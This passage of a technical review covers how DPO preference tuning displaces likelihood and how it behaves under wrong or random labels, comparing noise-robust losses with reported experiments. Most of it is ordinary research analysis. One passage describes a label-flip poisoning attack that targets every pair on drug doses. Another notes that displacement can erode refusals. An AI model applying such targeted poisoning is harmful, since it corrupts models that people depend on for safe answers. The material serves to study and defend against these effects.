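| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.70 | 70% | 82.3% |
| B | +0.15 | 15% | 10.2% |
| C | +0.10 | 10% | 6.4% |
| D (pushed down) | −0.95 | 5% | 1.1% |

D loses only 4 points, but A gains 12, and most of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody tried to lower. The effect is strongest when one token dominates and the rejected token is already rare.

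The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer. If this push and the downward push on the rejected answer acted at the same position after the same text, their side effects on the other tokens' scores would cancel exactly. In longer answers, the preceding text is different after the first word where the two answers differ, so the side effects cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for simple classifiers and rely on experiments for language models.

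Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and regularly measured the probability of many kinds of answers, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answers. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The models had become much more certain of what they already favoured, which may not be what people prefer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference tuning.

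The decline was worse after a longer SFT stage, which also concentrates the model's distribution more. This may partly explain why longer DPO training hurt the Zephyr model once SFT had run for more than one epoch.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, name three effects that they expect as DPO training continues:

- Drastic drop: the rejected answer's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's.
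- Degradation: training gradually stops raising the chosen answer and only suppresses the rejected one.
- Dispersion: both answers lose probability to answers outside the dataset.

This sequence appeared in a toy problem with four prompts and ten answers. The probability of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell as the probability of the unseen answers rose. The effects were milder when the rejected answers started out fairly probable, which agrees with the squeezing account.

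Yan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They show that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as steep as the slope for the chosen answer. If the chosen answer is 100 times as probable, the ratio is 100. But the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the slopes of their loss with respect to the two rewards are balanced. DPO's slopes with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way, so the difference must come from how a policy turns its parameters into probabilities.

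The squeezing effect and the CHES score give reasons to avoid different kinds of preference pairs. A high CHES score usually means that the two answers in a pair are too alike, while squeezing is worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answer. The safest pairs should therefore contain two clearly different answers that the model gives fairly often.

### Whether a fall is harmful

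A falling probability is not in itself a sign of failure. In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument that some fall is to be expected. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference policy. In that case:

average of log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average change in log-probability starts at zero and has to fall once the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B 50% each, and both are equally common among the chosen answers. If training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B, A's log-probability rises by 0.59 and B's falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 even if A is the better answer.

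Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall in their summarization runs. Win rates rose at first and dropped only after the fall passed a certain point. The researchers concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and may even be needed for improvement.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply when the chosen answers differ a lot from what the reference policy writes, as they may when other models wrote them. It also covers only how far the probability falls, and the refusal experiment shows that where that probability goes can matter more.

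Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump in larger models. They trained Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best trained models gave the chosen answers a moderate probability, and very large gaps in probability between chosen and rejected answers often went with worse performance.

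Policies that gave the chosen answers a lower probability produced more varied text, which seemed to help on open-ended prompts up to a point. Policies that gave the chosen answers a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall. A moderate fall can therefore be good for a chat model but bad for a model used mainly to recall facts. However, the probability changed along with the loss settings and the length of training, so it may partly reflect how far training had moved the policy rather than cause these differences.

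Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the probability of preferred answers has fallen too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a reversal in these tokens' entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and then began to fall, often around when the win probability peaked. Squeezing would produce this fall because it concentrates probability on a few tokens. The other sign, which they saw with the hinge loss, is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may slip into another language.

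Both signs are easy to record during training and more informative than the chosen answers' probability alone. But we can't tell from them whether the favoured tokens begin a refusal or a harmful answer, so safety training still needs a direct test of the model's behaviour.

### Filtering and extra terms in the loss

Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement and leaves the loss unchanged. It has the best evidence in the refusal experiment, but there it discarded at least 85% of the data. Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is probably often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has worked well without filtering. Discarding so much chat data would be hard to justify unless the model's answers had visibly deteriorated.

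A more common remedy is to add an SFT term, which rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer probable:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

According to Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Nemotron both used a term of this kind. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate by more. When Shi and colleagues tried four values of λ, the term made little difference to quality if it was too weak to change the chosen answers' probability, but a stronger term could raise that probability past the best range, so λ needs tuning.

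DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference policy. This targets displacement directly, but a strong penalty could also block useful changes. The argument from Rafailov and colleagues suggests that if the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference policy, the only policy that lowers none of their probabilities is the reference policy itself. Pal and colleagues also blamed displacement on pairs with a small edit distance, but edit distance was a poor predictor of displacement in tests by Razin and colleagues.

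Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This weakens squeezing because the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons against the usual model, which had SFT on only the chosen answers. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Part of that lead may reflect deterioration in the usual model, since the comparison was made after the same number of epochs and not at each model's best checkpoint.

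### Weakening the push on rejected answers

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

margin = implicit reward of chosen − f × implicit reward of rejected

Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, does the same thing by giving the rejected answer a smaller beta. Both methods are plain DPO when f is 1. Lowering f protects the chosen answer when the two gradients overlap, but makes the policy worse at ranking the pair. When f is very low, training behaves much like SFT on the chosen answers.

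Yang and colleagues show that DPO-Shift restores the chosen answers' probability. With f at 0.95, the typical probability per token on chosen UltraFeedback test answers was about 22%, compared with 5% after plain DPO. But the effect on quality was small. They tried 16 schedules for f on two models. Only seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama 3 8B, and only three did with Qwen 2 7B. A constant f of 0.95 scored slightly below DPO on Llama and the same on Qwen. DPO-Shift did better in a separate comparison, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen answer and considered how close each response was to it. This favours a method designed to stay close to chosen answers.

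When Yang and colleagues raised the setting f to 1.05, which strengthens the push on rejected answers, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty behind the DPO loss. If t is the ratio π/π_ref for an answer, the penalty is the average of t log t over the reference policy's answers. The average over all possible answers is lowest when the policy equals the reference, but t log t for a single answer is lowest when the policy gives that answer about 0.37 times its reference probability.

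They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy gives every dataset answer at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Like the null-space argument, this shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that training must lead to it.

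The proposed remedy, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when the trained model gives an answer the same probability as the reference model does. In effect, it divides beta by the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, so if an answer's probability halves, its beta doubles, which discourages a further fall.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for four epochs with DPO and, separately, with SquaredPO. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. The DPO figure seems to depend heavily on the setting. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the share was 35.57% with DPO and 1.64% with SquaredPO.

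The next table compares the Llama models with the model they started from, along with the chi-squared method.

| Loss | Ratio with the lowest penalty | Win rate after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| Chi-squared | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's steep decline, but it never clearly improves on the starting model. DPO after one epoch has the highest win rate in the table, though the differences there are within the margin of error. The chosen answers still lose some probability under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that the penalty must be lowest at a ratio of 1 or more to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that this condition is enough.

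All three losses used a beta of 0.01, which probably restrains SquaredPO much more than DPO. DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 460 to reach a margin of 4.6. SquaredPO reaches the same margin with a gap of only 4.6 if the chosen answer keeps its reference probability and the rejected answer falls to 1% of its own. SquaredPO's stability may therefore come largely from moving the policy less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare it with DPO runs that use a larger beta and end at a similar KL divergence.

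## What wrong and random labels do to DPO

Likelihood displacement can occur even when every label is right. Real preference data also contain wrong labels, and the DPO loss treats every label as certain. The harm depends on both the kind and the number of mistakes. It may also grow with training, because the model can learn individual wrong labels over a long run.

### Kinds of wrong label

The simplest mistake is a random flip, where a labeller clicks the wrong button or a script swaps two columns, and every pair is equally likely to be affected. The flip rate is the fraction of pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are swapped.

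Other mistakes occur mostly when the two options, such as two summaries, are so close in quality that the choice between them is nearly random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by flipping labels more often when the gap in quality is small, and describes this as more realistic than a uniform flip rate. Tastes also differ, so a label can be right for the person who gave it and wrong for someone else. DPO pools these different tastes into a Borda count.

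Consistent bias is harder to deal with because the errors all point the same way. Suppose careful readers prefer a short answer to a padded one 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If a judge's bias toward length adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer, that judge prefers the short one only 36% of the time. This reverses the preference, and collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct it.

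*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies the last kind, tampering. An attacker can choose which pairs to flip, so a low overall flip rate offers little protection. In a dataset of 64,000 pairs, someone who flips all 640 pairs about drug doses changes 1% of the labels but makes every label on that subject wrong.

| Kind of noise | What more labels from the same source reveal |
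|---|---|
| Random flips | The right order, if the flip rate is below 50% |
| Close calls | That the two answers are nearly equal |
| Disagreement between people | How many people take each side, but not whom to follow |
| Consistent bias | The biased order, with growing confidence |
| Tampering | Whatever the attacker arranged |

### Random flips with unlimited labels

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the flip rate is e. The dataset records A as the chosen answer in two cases. Either the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped:

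observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the observed preference. Flips shrink this ideal margin from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. It stays positive, so A still ranks above B.

The next table repeats the calculation for other flip rates. Its last column, 1/(1 − 2e)², shows how quickly the need for data grows.

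| Flip rate | Observed preference for A | Ideal margin | Growth in pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a 99% preference has an ideal margin of 1.35, not much more than the 1.05 for a 90% preference. The gaps also stop adding up. If people prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, the Bradley-Terry model puts the true gap between A and C at 4.39. After the flips, the two smaller gaps add up to 2.09, but the observed gap between A and C is only 1.34. Randomly flipped labels therefore don't fit the Bradley-Terry model even when the true preferences do. Flips do help in one way, because they keep the ideal margin finite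 for an answer that people always prefer. At a flip rate of 20%, that margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and a hinge loss under the conditions of real training, where both the data and the number of steps are limited. Im and Li assume that prompts fall into two clusters that call for opposite answers. If the clusters are tight, far apart and large enough, the trained model ranks almost every new pair correctly until the flip rate comes close to 50%. If the clusters overlap, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as the last column of the table. Im and Li expect the result to hold when some pairs are likelier to flip than others, with the average rate in place of e. Deliberately chosen flips would require a worst-case analysis, which would give a higher bound on the error.

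To test the prediction, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on statements that either do or don't express an attitude. The two classes were 18.3 units apart in the model's internal representation for "willingness to make acausal trades", but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy held up to a higher rate of flipped labels on the acausal trade statements. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the classes further and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and tolerated less. How much label noise training can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model.

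The proof covers only early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It also covers only how well the model ranks short answers, not how well it writes.

### Learning the flipped labels

The calculation with unlimited labels assumes that mistakes average out, but most datasets have only one label per pair. If that label is wrong, the pair's loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit in the wrong direction. A model flexible enough to recognize individual pairs can learn each wrong label as an exception.

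The gradient weight makes this more likely. Suppose the model has learned a sound general rule that gives the better answer in every pair a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.119. The loss treats a flipped pair as a serious error and gives it a weight of 0.881, which is 7.4 times as large. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, they account for about 65% of the total weight.

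If the model could learn only the general rule, the flipped labels would do limited harm. Training would settle at a margin of 1.39, where the gradients from the clean and flipped pairs cancel. But a large model can lower the loss further by applying the rule to the clean pairs and memorizing the flipped ones.

A flipped label used once in training produces one update in the wrong direction, which correct labels on similar pairs can offset. Training for three epochs repeats each mistake three times, whereas one pass over three times as many distinct pairs would introduce different mistakes that partly cancel each other.

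A model may even memorize wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers fitted the wrong answers earlier than the right ones, apparently because each wrong example produced a larger training signal. The networks processed the whole dataset at every step, which DPO runs don't do, so the order may differ for DPO.

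*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) gives better evidence that DPO fits labels one by one. In it, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained for two to three epochs on 5,240 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena reached a training loss of 0.031. If just 5% of those labels were random errors, a model that couldn't recognize individual pairs would have a loss of at least 0.20. As the loss fell, the model's MT-Bench score barely changed, going from 6.64 after a quarter of the run to 6.72 at the end. The original Zephyr runs also overfitted early without getting worse.

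One reason may be that the policy can fit a wrong label while still preferring the better answer. Suppose the better answer starts 30 units of log-probability ahead but is labeled as the worse one. With beta at 0.1, moving the margin to 2 in the wrong direction cuts that lead by 20 units, to 10. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) supports this explanation. In DPO runs on three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, training rarely changed which answer in a pair was more probable before overfitting set in. It mostly widened margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Memorizing a wrong label can therefore leave the better answer more probable, and the main risk is that training on that label also changes what the policy writes for other prompts.

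### How noisy real datasets are

Nobody knows the true error rate of a large preference dataset, because that would require a correct label for every pair. Researchers instead measure how often two sources of labels disagree. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected such figures from earlier work:

| Data | Source of the labels | Disagreement |
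|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People | 19–37% |
| MT-Bench | AI judges | 15–34% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judges | 22–36% |
| Reddit summaries | AI judges and reward models | 21–27% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reward model | 26% |
| WebGPT | Reward models | 35% |

Other estimates fall in the same range. Im and Li cite 25% to 30% for Anthropic's dialogue data, similar to the disagreement Djuhera and colleagues found in four open datasets.

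These figures are disagreement rates, not error rates. When two sources disagree about a pair, either may be wrong, or the pair may be too close to have a right answer. If the original label and the check are each independently wrong on 15% of pairs, they disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of them. A 25% disagreement rate is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 15%. But if both sources share a bias, such as preferring longer responses, the disagreement rate misses the errors they have in common.

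Existing noise also leads experiments that add label flips to understate the harm from noise relative to clean data. If 15% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 25% of all its labels brings the share of wrong labels to 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 33%. The comparison run, with no added flips, still has 15% wrong labels.

### How much quality DPO loses

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by training an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as correct. A 770-million-parameter T5 model then summarized Reddit posts and replied in dialogues. The reward model labelled pairs of these outputs, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They trained the T5 model on the resulting pairs with plain DPO, at a beta of 0.5, and used the same reward model to compare its outputs with the SFT model's. They repeated each experiment with five to ten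 seeds.

At flip rates below 0.3, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 0.4, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still beat the SFT model more than half the time at a flip rate of 0.45, but not at 0.5, where the labels carried no information. The steeper decline fits the formula for random flips, in which the signal is proportional to 1 − 2e at flip rate e. The first 10 points of noise reduce this factor from 1 to 0.8, removing a fifth of the signal, while the step from 0.4 to 0.5 removes all that remains.

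Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between random flips and mistakes on close calls at the same noise rate, even though the wrongly rejected answer in a close call is only slightly better. They got the same result for a simulated judge with random errors in its scores. All three kinds of noise were unsystematic, so the result doesn't extend to a judge who consistently favours long answers.

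Filtering affected the three kinds of label noise differently. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs in which the reward model gave the two answers similar scores. This helped against mistakes on close calls and against judge error, even at a threshold that removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, because the filter was based only on the size of the score gap, not on whether the label agreed with the scores. A stricter threshold left too few pairs and lowered performance for all three kinds. The filter also used the true reward, which developers don't have in practice.

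Raising beta did not help either, and sometimes hurt, possibly because of how DPO weights the gradient. Suppose training has opened a log-ratio gap of 10 in favour of the better answers. A flipped pair then has 2.7 times the weight of a clean one if beta is 0.1, but 148 times the weight if beta is 0.5. With a larger beta, the weight on correct pairs shrinks toward zero sooner, so the flipped pairs dominate the gradient. Devanathan and colleagues also got their best result on human labels with a very small beta, 0.00625, which raised the MT-Bench score from 6.72 to 7.18. They chose it from eleven values using MT-Bench itself, so some of that gain may be luck.

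*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports much milder damage. In its experiment, PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, learned to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the labels and judged the results. The SFT model won 47.7% of comparisons with the larger model's plans, and DPO raised this to 83.2%. With flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, DPO won 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6%. Flipping 30% of the labels therefore removed about a tenth of DPO's gain over the SFT model.

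These small losses may not generalize, for two reasons. First, the pairs were unusually easy to tell apart. After training on clean labels, DPO's implicit reward ranked 94% of similar test pairs correctly, and Im and Li predict high tolerance when pairs are this well separated. Second, each setting used a single seed, and the researchers reported the best of the last few checkpoints before the answers began to run past the length limit. That choice could hide a late decline.

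In Devanathan and colleagues' main experiment, the amount of noise made almost no difference to MT-Bench scores. In an appendix, they repeated the test on two larger datasets and got a different result. The starting model scored 6.75.

| Flip rate | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo labels | Chatbot Arena, human labels | UltraFeedback | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 | 7.23 | 6.44 |
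| 5% | 6.96 | 6.76 | 6.87 | 6.45 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 | 6.69 | 6.27 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 | 5.93 | 5.66 |

The two Chatbot Arena columns can't show that DPO resists noise. At a 75% flip rate, most labels should be wrong, so a model that learned from them would get worse. A flat score suggests that training on the 5,240 pairs had little effect on what MT-Bench measures, whether the labels were right or wrong.

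UltraFeedback is the more informative case because DPO clearly improved the model there. Flipping 25% of the labels erased that improvement, and random labels left the model well below its starting point. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result, with 20% flips lowering plain DPO's MT-Bench score by 0.47 points. Devanathan and colleagues also trained on a random quarter of UltraFeedback without added flips, and the model scored 7.38, slightly better than with all the data. On this dataset, removing three quarters of the pairs did less harm than flipping 5% of them. The drop at 5% looks too large compared with the smaller drop between 5% and 25%, so part of it is probably chance, but the comparison still suggests that developers can discard doubtful pairs without much harm.

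Existing noise may explain part of the difference between UltraFeedback and the plans. If 15% of UltraFeedback's labels were already wrong, the run with 25% added flips had about 33% wrong labels, close to the range where Gao and colleagues saw the losses steepen. UltraFeedback also covers far more varied prompts, so its preferences are probably harder to separate.

The implicit reward also ranks pairs less accurately when labels are noisy. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), its accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the added flip rate rose from 0 to 40%. The test labels are noisy too, so both figures understate the true accuracy. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect ranking would score 75%, and the two results would correspond to true accuracies of about 77% and 60%.

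### Noise and long training together

If memorizing wrong labels does real damage, noise should hurt more as training continues. Few experiments test this directly. Most studies of noise vary the flip rate but train for a fixed time, while most studies of long training don't add noise to the labels.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* comes closest, since it tracks accuracy over the training steps at several flip rates. But this accuracy measures how well the implicit reward ranks pairs, not the quality of the policy's answers. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that errors can build up when developers run DPO in several rounds and use each round's policy as the next round's reference. This is plausible, because a later round measures change from a policy that has already learned the earlier mistakes.

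A proper test would involve training at several flip rates, saving checkpoints over at least three epochs, and measuring win rate and KL divergence at each checkpoint. Win rates fall late in training even on ordinary data, so a decline in the noisy runs would prove little unless it began earlier or was steeper at higher flip rates. To separate memorization from the effect of taking more steps, the test would also need to compare training on repeated pairs with training for the same number of steps on distinct pairs. If the policy trained on repeated pairs did worse, and the difference grew with the flip rate, memorization would be the likely cause.

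Until someone runs that test, the case for stopping earlier on noisy data rests mainly on theory. Following the advice takes little extra work, because a developer who already selects checkpoints by win rate will catch an early peak whatever its cause. But the win rate has to come from a judge that doesn't share the labels' bias. If the same judge labelled the training pairs and scores the checkpoints, its bias toward long answers will make longer answers look like progress.

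### What a separate reward model changes

A reward model trained on the same pairs minimizes the same loss as DPO, so random flips shrink its reward gaps too, and it can memorize the same wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested reward models of several sizes with flipped labels. Their accuracy was largely unaffected up to some level of noise, while their confidence changed. This matches the formula, in which moderate noise changes the size of the margins but not their order.

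Smaller reward gaps have a fairly mild effect on the reinforcement learning step. If noise halves every gap, the KL penalty doubles relative to the reward, so the policy stays closer to the reference. The developer can undo this by halving beta.

RLHF also trains the reward model and the policy separately, so a developer can stop training the reward model before it memorizes many wrong labels, then train the policy for as long as its answers improve. DPO does both in one run, so stopping early to avoid the wrong labels also limits what the policy learns from the right ones. Memorizing a wrong label for a single answer also does less harm in a reward model, because the policy will probably never write exactly that answer. In DPO, the same error changes the policy directly and affects its other answers too.

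If wrong labels lead the reward model to overrate a whole style of answer, reinforcement learning will tend to find that style and use it more. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter reward models lowered the true reward for every reinforcement learning algorithm tested. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which proposes a corrected loss for a known flip rate, also cites evidence that reward models are sensitive to noise in real data. These experiments don't compare answers from DPO and RLHF models trained on the same flipped pairs, so they don't show which method loses more quality at a given flip rate.

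## Losses designed for noisy labels

Several newer losses drop DPO's assumption that every label is right. Some correct for an overall flip rate that the developer supplies, and others weight each label using the policy's margins.

### Correcting for an overall flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability e and mixes the normal and swapped losses in that proportion:

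conservative loss = −(1 − e) log σ(margin) − e log σ(−margin)

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − (1 − e), which reaches zero when σ(margin) = 1 − e. At e = 0.2, that happens at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, and training lowers any margin above that value. A pair with one label therefore has a finite target margin, whereas plain DPO would keep widening it.

When each pair has many labels, label smoothing makes the estimate worse. For a 90% preference, randomly flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.05, and the smoothing in conservative DPO shrinks it further, to 0.59. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the conservative loss as an upper bound on the exact loss for noisy labels and notes that the conservative loss is biased.

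Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [ −(1 − e) log σ(margin) + e log σ(−margin) ] / (1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels have been flipped at random, the swapped terms cancel on average and leave the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In the example, the ideal margin returns to 2.20. The correction also magnifies chance variation. For log-linear policies and a reference policy with good coverage, the proven bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), a factor of 1.67 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%.

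The cancellation works only if e is right. With unlimited labels, robust DPO trains towards this preference:

target preference = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e)

Setting e too high does more harm than setting it too low. If the true flip rate is 10%, the 90% preference shows up as 82%. A developer who sets e to 0.2 then gets a target of 103%, which no margin can reach, so training pushes the margin up without limit. If the true rate is 20% and the developer sets e to 0.1, the target is 80%, and the margin recovers from 1.05 to 1.39. The disagreement rate between two sources of labels is therefore a risky choice for e, because it can be much higher than the error rate.

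### The two corrections in a long run

Robust DPO has a simple gradient weight:

weight = σ(−margin) + e / (1 − 2e)

The first term is plain DPO's weight. The second is a constant, equal to one third at e = 0.2, so the loss keeps increasing every pair's margin, however large it already is. The next table compares the three losses at e = 0.2, where a negative weight means the loss decreases the margin.

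| Margin | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 1.214 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| 1.39 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.452 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.193 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.200 | 0.333 |

In robust DPO, the gradients from correct and incorrect labels are meant to offset each other, which they can do while the policy is learning general rules that cover many pairs. Once the policy can recognize individual pairs, it can widen the margin in favor of the recorded preference on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. At a margin of 10, robust DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is still over 7,000 times as large as plain DPO's. Conservative DPO should therefore hold up better over many epochs, and robust DPO should suit a single pass over the data.

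The available experiment found the opposite over two epochs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with added random label flips. They gave robust and conservative DPO the true rate of added flips. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a baseline, plain DPO trained for two epochs on the original labels. At a 30% flip rate, the second epoch raised the win rate against this baseline from 26.8% to 40.0% for robust DPO, from 26.4% to 34.5% for plain DPO, and from 25.7% to only 29.9% for conservative DPO.

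These runs probably ended before over-optimization could set in. On the original labels, plain DPO's win rate rose from 37.8% to 50.0% in the second epoch. Beta was 0.01, so a margin of 1.39 required a log-ratio gap of 139. A steady push helps a policy that hasn't yet moved far enough, but could damage it later. Even with 30% of labels flipped, the second epoch added 8 points, which suggests that stopping early is a poor remedy for noise when the policy is still improving.

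### Using the policy's own margins

A loss that uses a single flip rate applies the same correction to every pair. The policy's margins can help identify which labels are wrong. Once a policy has learned a sound general rule, a mislabeled pair tends to have a negative margin, and plain DPO gives pairs with negative margins the most weight.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, lowers their weight with one extra setting, β′:

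Dr. DPO loss = −β′ × log( average of σ(margin)^(1/β′) )

At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO pushes on each pair in proportion to σ(margin) × σ(−margin). A pair with a margin of −2 then gets the same push as one with a margin of 2, whereas plain DPO would push it 7.4 times as hard. A very large β′ brings back plain DPO. The name refers to distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that train for a range of reweighted versions of the data. The paper separates low-quality examples from wrongly ordered pairs and argues that ordinary beta already protects DPO against low-quality examples. Beta evidently does less against wrongly ordered pairs, since Gao and colleagues found that raising it didn't help with flipped labels.

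Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), the method Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair its own reliability w, between 0 and 1:

loss = −log( w σ(margin) + (1 − w) σ(−margin) ) + penalty on w

A pair with w = 1 trains as in plain DPO, one with w = ½ has no influence, and one with w = 0 trains with its label reversed. The penalty is zero at w = 1, rises as w falls, and then levels off, so only strong evidence can reverse a label. Training alternates between updating the policy and recomputing the weights with a short formula. Because margins grow during training, the formula first divides each one by their typical spread.

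In the language model runs, a pair began to lose weight when its margin was more than 0.85 spreads below zero. With these settings, w could not fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label, but it nearly deleted some pairs. At w = 0.54 and a margin of −2, the gradient weight is about 0.02, compared with 0.88 in plain DPO.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do reverse labels. Posterior label correction treats each pair as a mixture of three cases, with shares q that add up to 1:

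corrected loss = q(clean) × DPO loss + q(flipped) × swapped DPO loss + q(tie) × log(1 + exp(|margin|))

The last term is smallest at a margin of zero, so it discourages a strong preference either way. All margins start at zero and carry no information at first, so the first 7% of training uses plain DPO. After that, the corrected loss replaces up to 85% of the DPO loss on pairs where one of the three cases clearly dominates.

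To compute the shares, PLC-DPO subtracts the running average from each margin and divides by the standard deviation. This can mark a pair as flipped even when the policy agrees with its label. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a score of −1. With the main settings, and if the three cases start out equally likely, its flipped share is about 91%. RW-DPO avoids this because it doesn't subtract the average.

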